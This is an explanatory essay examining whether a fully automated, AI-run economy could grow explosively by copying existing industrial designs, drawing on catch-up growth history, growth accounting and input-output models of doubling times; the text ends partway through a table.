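# Would an AI-driven industrial explosion mostly copy known designs?

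## The argument and the terms it uses

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production. It would begin once automated factories and robots could build more factories and robots, so that industry no longer depended on the supply of human workers. No economy has grown this way. In the wider debate about how advanced AI would affect economic growth, people disagree about how fast such an expansion could go and how long it could last.

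Part of the disagreement is about designs. Suppose machines could do all physical and mental work, and their owners wanted ten times as much industry. They would need roughly ten times as many steelworks, power stations, chip plants and copper mines. Would they mostly build these from existing designs, or would they find at some point that the familiar kinds of mine or power station were no longer adequate and have to invent replacements? The answer affects how fast industry could grow, because copying a working machine tends to take less time than inventing one.

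Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they themselves call rough. Their tentative estimate is that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it, the world's stock of robots and similar machines might double in about a year, with later doublings coming faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from the US government's accounts of what every industry buys from every other. Binder works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, and he assumed no new technology beyond the automation itself. The independent researcher Carl Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), ties growth to how quickly a machine economy could copy its own components, perhaps every few months. (These estimates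 are less independent than they look. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of its two methods, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.)

The economist Matt Clancy, one of the sceptics, debated the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in 2023. In the published exchange, *The Great Inflection?*, both estimated how likely the economy would be to grow at ten times its past rate for at least a decade, given AI that can do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu said 65%, while Clancy said 10% to 20% because he expects a great many small bottlenecks, including raw materials.

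Both sides assume full automation, meaning that AI and machines can do every task that production needs at a competitive cost. A robot that can weld but costs more than a welder would change little. Binder does not forecast when full automation will happen. He writes that current systems are not close to it and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His work therefore shows that an industrial explosion is possible but, as Grilo (2026) remarked in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, reveals "very little about its likelihood". An explosion might still be possible if automation were nearly complete. Binder thinks that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one.

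### Growth rates and doubling times

When output grows continuously at a rate *g* per year, it doubles every 0.69/*g* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 10% a year, doubling takes about seven years. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his article, estimates a rate of 0.59 a year for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes, which gives a doubling time of 0.69/0.59, or about 1.2 years. Such an economy would grow by about 80% in its first year, rather than 59%, because new factories would start building more factories before the year ended.

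Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, and hundredfold growth 6.6.

| Growth rate per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 115 years | 230 years |
| 6% | 12 years | 38 years | 77 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 59% | 1.2 years | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

The pace in the bottom row assumes an economy already geared towards making machinery. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow that fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy output would take roughly four years.

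Each doubling adds as much capacity as existed before it, which matters for any dispute about resources. The first doubling adds one more copy of present-day industry. The last doubling on the way to a hundredfold expansion adds fifty copies, and at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, it would take fourteen months. A mine or power plant that is adequate for the first doubling could be wholly inadequate for the sixth. If problems began at ten times today's output, engineers would have less than four years to fix them before output was due to reach a hundred times today's level.

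Binder calculates how physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, would double. He declines to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would collapse once machines made everything, including more machines. Clancy and Besiroglu, by contrast, were betting on measured economic growth, which can grow at a different rate from physical output. Clancy expects that the products of industries with explosive progress would become cheap and stop counting for much of GDP, which could happen even while steel production kept rising. So his 10% to 20% is not a forecast of how likely Binder's doublings are, even assuming full automation.

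### The argument for growth at copying speed

The case for fast growth from known designs draws on several of these writers, and not all of them would sign every line of it. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Copying a working technique is faster than inventing a new one.
2. Working designs already exist for everything that an automated economy must build.
3. Human labour is the one major input that industry cannot manufacture, and full automation removes that limit.
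4. So an automated economy could grow at the speed of economies that copy, or faster.

The evidence for the advantage of copying comes from comparing rich countries with countries that caught up with them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines the frontier as the country or countries with the highest technology and output per person. Growth at the frontier depends on inventing better techniques, and output per person there has grown about 2% a year since 1900. Catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy adopts techniques and machines already in use elsewhere, can be much faster. According to *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995), output per person grew well over 6% a year in Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore.

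The claim that working designs exist has a large exception, the automated worker. Nobody has yet made a robot and an AI system that can together do any job in a factory. Binder's calculation excludes technological improvement "beyond that required to automate human labor", so the argument assumes that the automated worker has been invented and relies on existing designs for the rest of industry.

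The argument depends mostly on labour. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research group that studies trends in AI, identifies labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Davidson explains why this matters by imagining an economy that keeps adding machines while the number of workers and the level of technology stay the same. Eventually every worker has as many machines as they can use, and another machine adds almost nothing.

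The same point takes one line of algebra. Let *K* be the stock of machines and buildings, *Y* the yearly output, *s* the share of output that people reinvest, and *δ* the share of the stock that wears out each year. The stock then grows at the rate

*g* = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *δ*

With a fixed workforce, each new machine raises output by less than the last one did. Output per unit of capital, *Y*/*K*, falls, and growth slows towards zero unless technology improves, which is why frontier economies need a steady supply of inventions. If robots do the work instead and are counted as part of *K*, and doubling the whole stock doubles output, then *Y*/*K* stays constant and growth continues at the same rate without any inventions.

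Binder's conclusion therefore rests mainly on the algebra, not on the comparison with East Asia. Standard theory predicts that growth at the frontier requires new ideas, but he replies that this holds only where nobody can manufacture workers. There are reasons to doubt the comparison with South Korea, but they don't refute the algebra. The algebra has its own weakness, which is the condition "if doubling the whole stock doubles output". Twice as many smelters make twice as much copper only when they receive twice as much ore of the same quality.

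### The objection from scale

The objection starts there, and it has the same form:

1. A design works within some range of input prices and quantities.
2. Growth by factors of ten or a hundred would take industry out of that range, through poorer ores, scarce elements and limits on energy.
3. Outside the range industry needs new designs, and those arrive at the slower pace of invention.
4. So growth might begin at copying speed, but it would not stay there.

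An automated economy would also differ from a country that is catching up. A small country that copies a foreign steelworks can buy ore on a world market that it barely affects, and it operates at a scale that has already worked elsewhere. An automated industry ten times the size of today's would have no such example to follow, even if each of its factories looked familiar.

Binder accepts that designs suit prevailing prices. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he observes that firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so the methods economise on workers and rely on equipment that lasts for decades. He concludes that, with robots doing the work, firms could choose again from existing methods, including old ones, and grow faster than before. Evidently, a design can stop being the best choice without firms needing to invent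 a new one.

Much of the dispute lies in that gap. When copper ore gets poorer, a mining company may dig more rock with the same kind of mine and charge more. Its customers may switch to aluminium, which most overhead power lines already use. Anyone has to wait for a new invention only if both of these options fail or cost too much. The objection holds only if this last case occurs in a part of industry large enough to hold back the rest.

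Besiroglu sets critics a demanding standard of proof. The resource they point to must be vital to the economy and extremely hard to replace, even with much more advanced technology, and even a formidable effort must fail to raise its supply by something like a factor of ten. Hardly anything would meet this standard, and he regards the usual examples as weak until someone supplies the evidence. But the standard suits the claim that a shortage would stop explosive growth altogether, which is stronger than the claim at issue here. A critic who says only that *known* designs would run out can concede that better technology would solve the problem. This critic has to show that no existing design would solve it at a tolerable cost, which is easier to show but implies only a delay for as long as the invention takes.

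Epoch AI's answer to worries about resources has the same limitation. The group estimates that energy use could expand a thousandfold and urban land about a hundredfold. These figures measure the room for growth but don't show whether present-day equipment could achieve it.

The objection may also be sound but matter little. Binder expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail long before minerals run short, because within a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would be inventing things of their own. The calculations in the first three parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* use only existing or historical methods, and the fourth part lifts that restriction. The distinction is worth keeping because fast growth by copying and fast growth by AI invention may look alike but rest on different evidence.

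### What counts as a known design

A known design is a product or production process that already works at industrial scale, or did in the past. In arguments about growth, people use the phrase loosely to mean the product, the process that makes it, or the supply of ore, energy and parts that the process uses. These can differ widely, as they do for an electric motor.

As a product, the motor is a very safe example of a known design that can be copied. Engineers have the drawings, and the billionth motor built from them will work like the first, because how a motor works doesn't depend on how many others exist.

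The process is a factory with machines that draw wire, wind coils and assemble the parts. A company can build many more factories like it, and each will run if its suppliers have expanded too. The layout may be a poor choice for an economy in which labour costs almost nothing, so copying it may be wasteful. Such waste slows growth, but growth can continue without a new invention.

Supply is different because nobody can copy an ore deposit. A mining company can duplicate its trucks, crushers and flotation tanks, but it must use them on a different deposit, and companies tend to mine the better deposits first. If the new ore contains half as much copper, the same equipment must process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, as Binder notes in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The amount of machinery needed per motor therefore depends on how many motors the world has already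 built. So the premise that working designs exist for everything is strongest for products and weakest for supply.

Binder argues that metals could become considerably more expensive without slowing the whole economy much, because mining is only about 1% of output. He is more concerned about oil, because he estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's reserves. The designs for engines and refineries would still work, but there would be little oil left for them to use. The replacements he considers, solar panels with batteries and nuclear plants, are also known designs, but at today's production costs an economy that relied on them would take closer to two years than one to double.

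## Why copying has been faster than inventing

Most of the evidence on how fast people can copy technology comes from countries that industrialised late. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that their industries often grew faster than Britain's had, because a latecomer could start with the newest of the machines and methods that others had spent generations developing. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to industrialise in sudden spurts, with banks or governments raising the large sums that modern plants required.

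*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains the advantage by comparing the age of a country's machines with the age of their designs. Suppose a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old steel mill that was up to date when it opened. The new mill is better by twenty years of invention. A follower replaces a mill of the same age, but its design was already thirty years old when it opened. If the follower builds the same new mill as the leader, it gains fifty years of invention at once. It can do this only once per mill, so its growth should slow towards the leader's as the obsolete mills disappear, which is why Abramovitz called catching up self-limiting.

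He checked the idea against estimates of output per hour in sixteen industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The rank correlation between a country's starting level and its later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean the countries grew in exact reverse order of their starting productivity. The correlation varied more over shorter periods. It was −0.92 from 1950 to 1979 but only −0.32 from 1870 to 1890, and +0.48 from 1938 to 1950, when war had wrecked several of the economies. The choice of countries also favours the hypothesis, because all sixteen were rich by 1979 and the sample leaves out countries that had just as much to copy but never managed to.

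Abramovitz attributed such failures to a lack of "social capability". By this he meant technical competence, roughly measured by years of schooling, and experience in running and financing large firms. Vested interests could also keep new methods out. He thought the countries with the best prospects were "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that no one knew exactly what social capability was or how to measure it.

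Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had already written an equation for one part of it, education. They started from the observation that better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner. Let *A* be the level of technology in use, *T* the level that would prevail if every known technique spread instantly, and *h* the education of the people who decide what to adopt. Then

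d*A*/d*t* = Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)

where Φ(*h*) is an adoption speed that rises with education. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology in use, which is Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)/*A*. Growth is fast when the country is far behind and its managers are able to adopt what they see elsewhere.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose inventors raise *T* by 2% a year, and Φ is 0.03 in a country with good schools and 0.01 in a country with poor ones.

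| Technology in use, relative to the frontier | Growth with good schools | Growth with poor schools |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 9% | 3% |
| One third | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.7% |

If both countries start at a quarter of the frontier level, the one with good schools grows at 9% a year at first. Its growth then slows to 2%, the same rate as the frontier, and it settles at 60% of the frontier level. The country with poor schools settles at one third. In general, the gap (*T* − *A*)/*A* settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by Φ(*h*), so a country that keeps copying can still remain behind.

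### What imitation costs

In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first direct measurements of what copying costs a firm, using data on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The costs covered the work from applied research to the start of marketing, including pilot plants and factory equipment. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

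The cost ratio varied widely around the average. Mansfield added in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of the products. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than the original innovation. In these cases, the innovator often had know-how that was not in its patents, gained from long experience with related products.

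These savings are too small to explain catch-up growth by themselves. A company that needs 70% of the time an inventor does can finish projects about 1.4 times as fast, whereas the East Asian economies grew at at least three times the frontier's rate. The backlog of existing inventions presumably matters more. A follower can adopt fifty years of other people's inventions in any order and many at once, while people at the frontier must wait for each invention and, on most evidence, need more and more research effort to keep up the same pace.

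Mansfield's imitators also had a harder task than an automated economy would, because they were rivals who had to work out a product for themselves. A company building a second factory from its own drawings would not need to do that research. If AI systems ran the first factory, the company could copy their know-how along with the software. For this kind of copying, the 1981 figures probably understate the advantage over inventing.

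### Where designs arrived and productivity did not

*Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Rodrik, 2013) found that manufacturing in poorer countries gained on that in richer ones, without any allowance for differences in policy, schooling or institutions. We would expect this if access to designs were enough for factories to catch up. In the main estimate, which covered 118 countries, manufacturing output per worker converged at 2.9% a year. At that rate, productivity in a manufacturing sector at a tenth of the frontier's level would grow nearly seven percentage points a year faster than at the frontier. Whole economies did not converge in this way, and Rodrik attributed this to how few people in poor countries worked in factories.

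This finding has not held up well, though it would otherwise be excellent evidence for the power of known designs. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) reassessed it in a paper also titled *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*. They used newer data for 68 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found no such convergence. Rodrik had relied on United Nations surveys that leave out small and unregistered firms. Even registered firms may not report workers they employ off the books, which makes output per worker look higher than it is.

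The two datasets give opposite results even for the same countries and years. For 48 countries between 1995 and 2005, Herrendorf and colleagues found convergence of 1.8% a year in the United Nations data and divergence of 1.0% a year in the newer data. When they dropped the countries where the surveys' coverage of workers had shrunk most, the convergence in the United Nations data was no longer statistically significant. Whole economies did converge in the newer data, but so slowly that a country with 10% of the frontier's productivity in 1990 would have reached only about 16% by 2018.

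Something similar happens with individual technologies. ChatGDP, a blog by a grantmaker who works on growth in poor countries, cites research by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, and the internet arrived only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use a technology after it arrives has been widening.

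The first premise of the argument for copying, that copying is faster than inventing, therefore holds only for people who have the skills, money and permission to copy. Full automation would by definition supply the skills, but not necessarily the permission. In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy listed planning permission, environmental reviews and professional licences among the things that would slow AI down. These resemble the vested interests that worried Abramovitz.

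### Borrowed technique and accumulated machines

A poor economy that grows fast is usually adopting better techniques while also adding machines, buildings and workers. These are different processes, though people call both of them copying. A country that replaces a hand loom with a foreign power loom is borrowing, and the new loom makes each worker more productive. Building a second power loom next to the first is accumulation, which uses no new foreign knowledge.

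Economists separate the two by growth accounting. If *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, then

growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + a remainder

The remainder is called total factor productivity growth. More machines and more work cannot account for it, so economists often attribute it to better technique, although it also includes errors and anything else they failed to measure.

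Young did this in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (working paper 1994, journal version 1995) for the four East Asian economies that had grown fastest. He went through thousands of pages of unpublished census tables to count workers by age, sex, education and hours. Multiplying his growth rates by his income shares gives the following breakdown, in percentage points a year. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude farming.

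| Economy | Growth of output | From capital | From labour | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The remainder accounts for about a third of growth in Hong Kong and none of it in Singapore. (Taiwan's drops to 1.9 if its public sector is measured the way other countries measure theirs.) Young concluded that output growth in these economies was almost unprecedented, but that their productivity growth was well within the range of rich countries and Latin America. Estimates by Kim and Lau, reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, similarly attribute 14% of South Korea's growth and 15% of Taiwan's to technical progress, compared with 49% in the United States and 71% in West Germany.

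Other economists disputed the result, especially for Singapore. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, estimated productivity growth from prices instead of quantities. If an economy adds machines without improving its techniques, each new machine should earn less than the last, but Hsieh found that the return to capital in Singapore had stayed constant. His estimates of annual productivity growth were more than two percentage points higher than Young's for Singapore and one point higher for Taiwan, but about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong. Tax breaks and subsidies for investors may have propped up returns in Singapore, so his figure is also open to doubt. Even if Hsieh is right, capital and labour accounted for roughly three-quarters of Singapore's growth.

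A more serious problem is that the accounting cannot cleanly separate the two sources. When a Korean company bought a modern Japanese machine, statisticians recorded most of its value as capital, including much of what made it better than an old one. Abramovitz had also pointed out that the chance to modernise makes investment more profitable, so countries with much to borrow tend to accumulate capital faster. Without foreign designs, South Korea would hardly have found good uses for so many machines. Borrowing could therefore have been important even though Young's remainders were small, but it would have achieved far less without an enormous amount of building.

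### Why accumulation slows down

As these economies built more capital, each unit of it produced less. In South Korea, output per unit of capital fell by 3.3% a year, so it more than halved in 24 years. It fell by about 3% a year in Singapore and 2.7% in Taiwan. Under the growth equation from the previous section, *g* = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *δ*, an economy whose *Y*/*K* halves must invest twice as large a share of its output to keep adding machines at the same gross rate.

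That is roughly what these countries did. Singapore invested 11% of its output in 1960 and 47% in 1984. South Korea's share rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. They also drew on reserves of workers. The share of Singapore's population that worked rose from 27% to 51%, and the share of its workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. These increases cannot be repeated, because a country that already invests 47% of its output cannot quadruple that share again.

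A simple calculation shows how strong this brake is. It assumes that owners of capital receive a third of income, the economy invests 40% of its output, 6% of its machines wear out each year, and the initial capital stock produces output worth half its value each year. Techniques stay fixed. The third and fourth columns compare a fixed workforce with robots that multiply along with the machines, assuming that the stock including robots is just as productive.

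| Stock of machines | Output with a fixed workforce | Growth of the stock, fixed workforce | Growth of the stock, robots multiply too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 6.6% | 14% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | below zero | 14% |

With a fixed workforce, the stock of machines would never reach eight times its original size, because long before then all investment would go into replacing worn-out machines. With robots, the stock would double every five years. The 40% investment share used here is that of a country whose people still consume most of what they make. If the robot economy reinvested everything, it would grow by 44% a year under the same assumptions.

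In Young's figures for South Korea, capital grew by 13.7% a year but contributed only 4.4 percentage points to growth, because its weight in the accounts was just 0.32. If machines did all the work, nearly all of the weight would move to capital, and output could grow about as fast as the stock of machines.

The word "nearly" is there because robots cannot make more land or minerals. Young left land out of the calculations for South Korea and Taiwan because it accounted for only a few percent of income outside farming, but its share could rise once labour is no longer scarce.

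### What East Asia can tell us about an automated economy

A fully automated world economy would have no richer economy to copy from. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, without new inventions *T* would stay constant, *A* would catch up with it, and growth from copying would end. The leading economies would still have some catching up to do internally, since not every factory uses the best known methods. But even if the average factory were only at 60% of the best known level, closing the gap would raise productivity by two-thirds, which is less than one doubling.

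Accumulation would remain, and a shortage of workers would no longer slow it. The comparison with East Asia is therefore better used as evidence that societies can build factories, power stations and ports quickly for decades, if they have the designs and keep finding people to staff them. It is misleading if it suggests that an automated world would grow fast for the reason Gerschenkron gave.

In an exchange with Clancy, Besiroglu cited the double-digit growth of China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason to judge the arguments for growth of about 20% a year on their merits rather than dismiss them, though not as proof that they were right. Clancy agreed that such accelerations had happened and that they gave some chance of another, but he noted that economists do not usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

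Clancy is right about the history, and his reply is a good one to Besiroglu's case, which relied on AI producing new ideas. It is weaker against an industrial explosion. East Asia experienced an influx of workers and machines. In Singapore, labour input, as adjusted for skills by Young, grew by 5.7% a year, far faster than any population can grow by births alone. Robots would allow that kind of influx to continue past the point at which Singapore ran out of people.

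Clancy remarked that growth of 20% a year for a decade would fit about ninety years of technological progress into ten, and that ninety years had once been enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. This follows if growth comes from better technique, but if it comes from accumulation, industry would end the decade making roughly six times as much of what it already makes.

A fully automated economy could therefore grow faster than the roughly 10% a year seen in East Asia. The East Asian economies had a limited supply of workers, and their people consumed more than half of output. Full automation would remove the limit on workers, and its owners might choose to consume a smaller share of output. ChatGDP assumes growth of 18% a year under full automation, a figure taken from a model by Korinek and Suh, while Binder's estimate is 59%. The East Asian record can't be used to choose between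 these figures, because none of those economies had machines that could replace all its workers.

For the same reason, the record cannot confirm the higher rates. Even the historical rates are partly in doubt. China's official statistics give growth of 9.2% a year from 1986 to 1998, but NBER's *How Fast Has China Grown?* (2001) summarises Young's estimate of 6.2%. Followers could also buy machines from countries that already made them in quantity, so their growth did not depend on how fast their own machine builders could expand. South Korea's capital input outside farming grew about 27-fold in 24 years, with much of the equipment coming from a world economy that was growing far more slowly. An automated world economy that grew 27-fold would have to make all of its own equipment.

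## How fast an automated economy could copy itself with today's methods

An economy that makes all its own equipment can expand only as fast as its machines can make more machines. In the simplest case, there is one kind of machine, which makes everything, including copies of itself. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines makes *g* dollars' worth of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out. If every new machine starts work immediately, the stock grows at rate *g*.

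If *g* is 0.5, for example, the original machines alone would take two years to build new machines worth as much as themselves. But the new machines also start building more as soon as they are finished, so the stock doubles in 1.4 years.

### Estimates from factories and from robots

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar applied this reasoning to American factories. They wrote that US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital, but they evidently meant trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024) gives the official figure for manufacturing's value added that year as $2.68 trillion. Capital of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 6% of the country's fixed assets, which the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2024) put at $85.9 trillion. The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio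 of value produced to capital.

That ratio is 0.48 a year. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that the stock could double in about two years, the time existing factories would need to produce their own value. If new factories began producing at once, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. The calculation ignores wear and assumes manufacturing could supply itself, but factories buy ore and electricity from mines and power stations, which would have to expand too.

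They then adjusted for things the ratio leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would cost something, though probably less than the workers they replaced. But automated factories could run day and night, and they thought very capable AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settled on a doubling time of roughly a year or less. Without the gain from better management, which is a guess, their estimate would have stayed closer to two years.

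The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But the robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owners expect to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owners would have to recover that cost about ten times as fast. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building one in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthened the estimate to between one and two years, then shortened it to about a year or less because AI would save the cost of engineers and managers. They trust this method less than the one based on factories.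 Their note's main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in about six weeks, but the economy he models takes around a year to double. This is because robots are only a small part of the equipment that industry needs, and the economy must also build steelworks, power stations and roads.

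### Why growth would not need better technology

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what growth theory predicts if machines can replace workers. In its simplest model, as in the algebra given earlier, growth continues without inventions. Growth in that model accelerates if inventors keep raising the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

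In these models, automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. Automating production is therefore the more dependable route to fast growth, and it needs no further inventions once the automated worker exists.

If something essential, such as land or minerals, is in fixed supply and technology doesn't change, growth would eventually stop, though that could take a long time. Natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5% while the stock of machines grew a hundredfold, output per machine would fall by only about a fifth (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79).

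Natural resources' share of income can stay at 5% only if firms can make up for scarcer resources by using more machines, for instance to dig deeper. Trammell and Korinek note that if machines were a poor enough substitute, the resource share would rise towards 100% and growth would stall. They doubt this will happen in the foreseeable future, but their models cannot show whether it will, because they treat all natural resources as a single quantity.

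### An economy with many industries

Machine makers need steel, steelworks need machines, and both need electricity. Any estimate of how fast such an economy could grow has to account for how much each industry needs from the others. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, the kind of accounts that Binder uses. The mathematician John von Neumann later showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind could expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines Leontief's tables with von Neumann's method.

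Binder describes each industry by a recipe, the fixed list of inputs and equipment it needs per dollar of output. He stores the recipes in three tables of numbers, or matrices, with a column for each industry and a row for each product:

- *M* gives the materials and services that an industry uses up, such as the steel in a car.
- *C* gives the equipment and buildings that it must have in place to produce a dollar of output a year.
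- *D* gives the part of this equipment that it must replace each year.

Let *x* be the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Mx* + *Dx* + *gCx*

Everything that industry makes therefore goes into materials, replacements or new equipment. The task is to find a growth rate and a mix of industries that satisfy the equation together, which mathematicians call an eigenvalue problem. Rearranging gives

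(*I* − *M* − *D*)⁻¹*Cx* = (1/*g*)*x*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is 1/*g*, and a theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that it comes with a workable mix, in which every industry has positive output. The resulting *g* is the maximum growth rate, the fastest that the economy can sustain with these recipes.

A made-up economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. One industry makes materials and the other makes machinery, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

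| Needed per dollar of yearly output | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines in place | $2 | $1 |

Suppose the machinery industry makes $100 worth of machines a year and uses up $40 worth of materials doing so. The materials industry must then make $50 worth, because it uses $10 worth itself. Each industry needs $100 worth of machines in place, for a total of $200. Of the $100 worth of new machines, $20 worth replace worn-out ones and $80 worth add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 80/200, or 0.40 a year, and doubles every 1.7 years.

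The wrong mix of industries slows growth. If the economy made $100 of materials as well as $100 of machinery, it would need $300 worth of machines, and $40 of the materials would go unused. Only $70 of new machines would be left to add to the $300, so the growth rate would drop to 0.23. Today's economy has the wrong mix in this sense, so Binder expects the first doubling to take several years.

Growth would also drop to 0.23 if poorer ore forced the materials industry to use $4 of machines per dollar of output instead of $2. The economy would again need $300 worth of machines to make $100 worth of new ones.

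### What the American tables give

Binder took his recipes from the 2017 US tables, which he reduced to 398 industries, and from companion statistics on their equipment and buildings. He added the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private firms rely on, which brought the total capital to about $34 trillion. He then introduced the costs of an automated economy one at a time.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate at current use of plants | Growth rate at emergency utilization | Doubling time at emergency utilization |
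|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in transport and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Emergency utilization is the output that managers tell the US Census Bureau their plants could sustain in a national emergency. It means running around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. The survey covers only manufacturing, so Binder used other statistics for mines, utilities and building firms. With robots and computers included, these longer hours raise the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.79.

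Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they work. He estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate at emergency utilization would be about 2.5 percentage points lower. He thinks an automated economy could somewhat exceed emergency utilization, because robots could maintain machines faster than people do.

Replacing workers costs little in the model. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost nonstop. A server and its share of a data centre cost $425,000 and supply the intelligence for about 130 workers. About 15 cents' worth of robots and computing equipment replaces each dollar of yearly wages for physical work.

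For mining and energy, he doubled the equipment that mines and wells need per unit of output, which lowered the growth rate to 0.70. He made this adjustment once, rather than raising the requirement each time the economy doubled.

With average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, the rate falls to 0.59, Binder's headline figure.

Binder allowed for consumption using a standard economic model in which people weigh goods today against more goods later. The rate of 0.32 corresponds to reinvesting a little over half of net output. He presents the rate as an illustration, because nobody knows how much the owners of an automated economy would save.

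Binder expects competition to push saving up. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. This argument is reasonable for rival powers, but it applies less to a world in which one country or company is far ahead, or in which voters decide how much to consume.

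In his shorter article, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That fits a maximum growth rate of about 0.8 per year, which leaves out mining costs and delays. Including them would raise the doubling time to more than two years.

### Waiting for factories to open

A delay costs much more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10% to its cost. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, the rest of the economy more than quadruples in that time.

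*The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a one-industry model. Let *k* be the growth rate without any delay, and let *t* be the time in years between making a piece of equipment and putting it to work. The equipment that starts work today came from the stock of machines that existed *t* years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*g* × *t*). So

*g* = *k* × exp(−*g* × *t*)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly. It is easy to solve by repeated guessing. For *k* = 0.79 and a delay of half a year, putting 0.79 into the right-hand side gives 0.53. Putting that back in gives 0.61, then 0.58, and the guesses soon settle at 0.59. Binder's full model, with a half-year delay for everything, gives 0.58, so the simple equation is a good approximation. (The match with his headline rate of 0.59 is a coincidence, since that figure includes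 mining costs and a shorter delay for equipment.)

Longer delays also reduce the benefit of more productive machines. Solving the equation for *k* = 0.79 and for machines that are twice as productive gives these growth rates:

| Delay | *k* = 0.79 | *k* = 1.58 |
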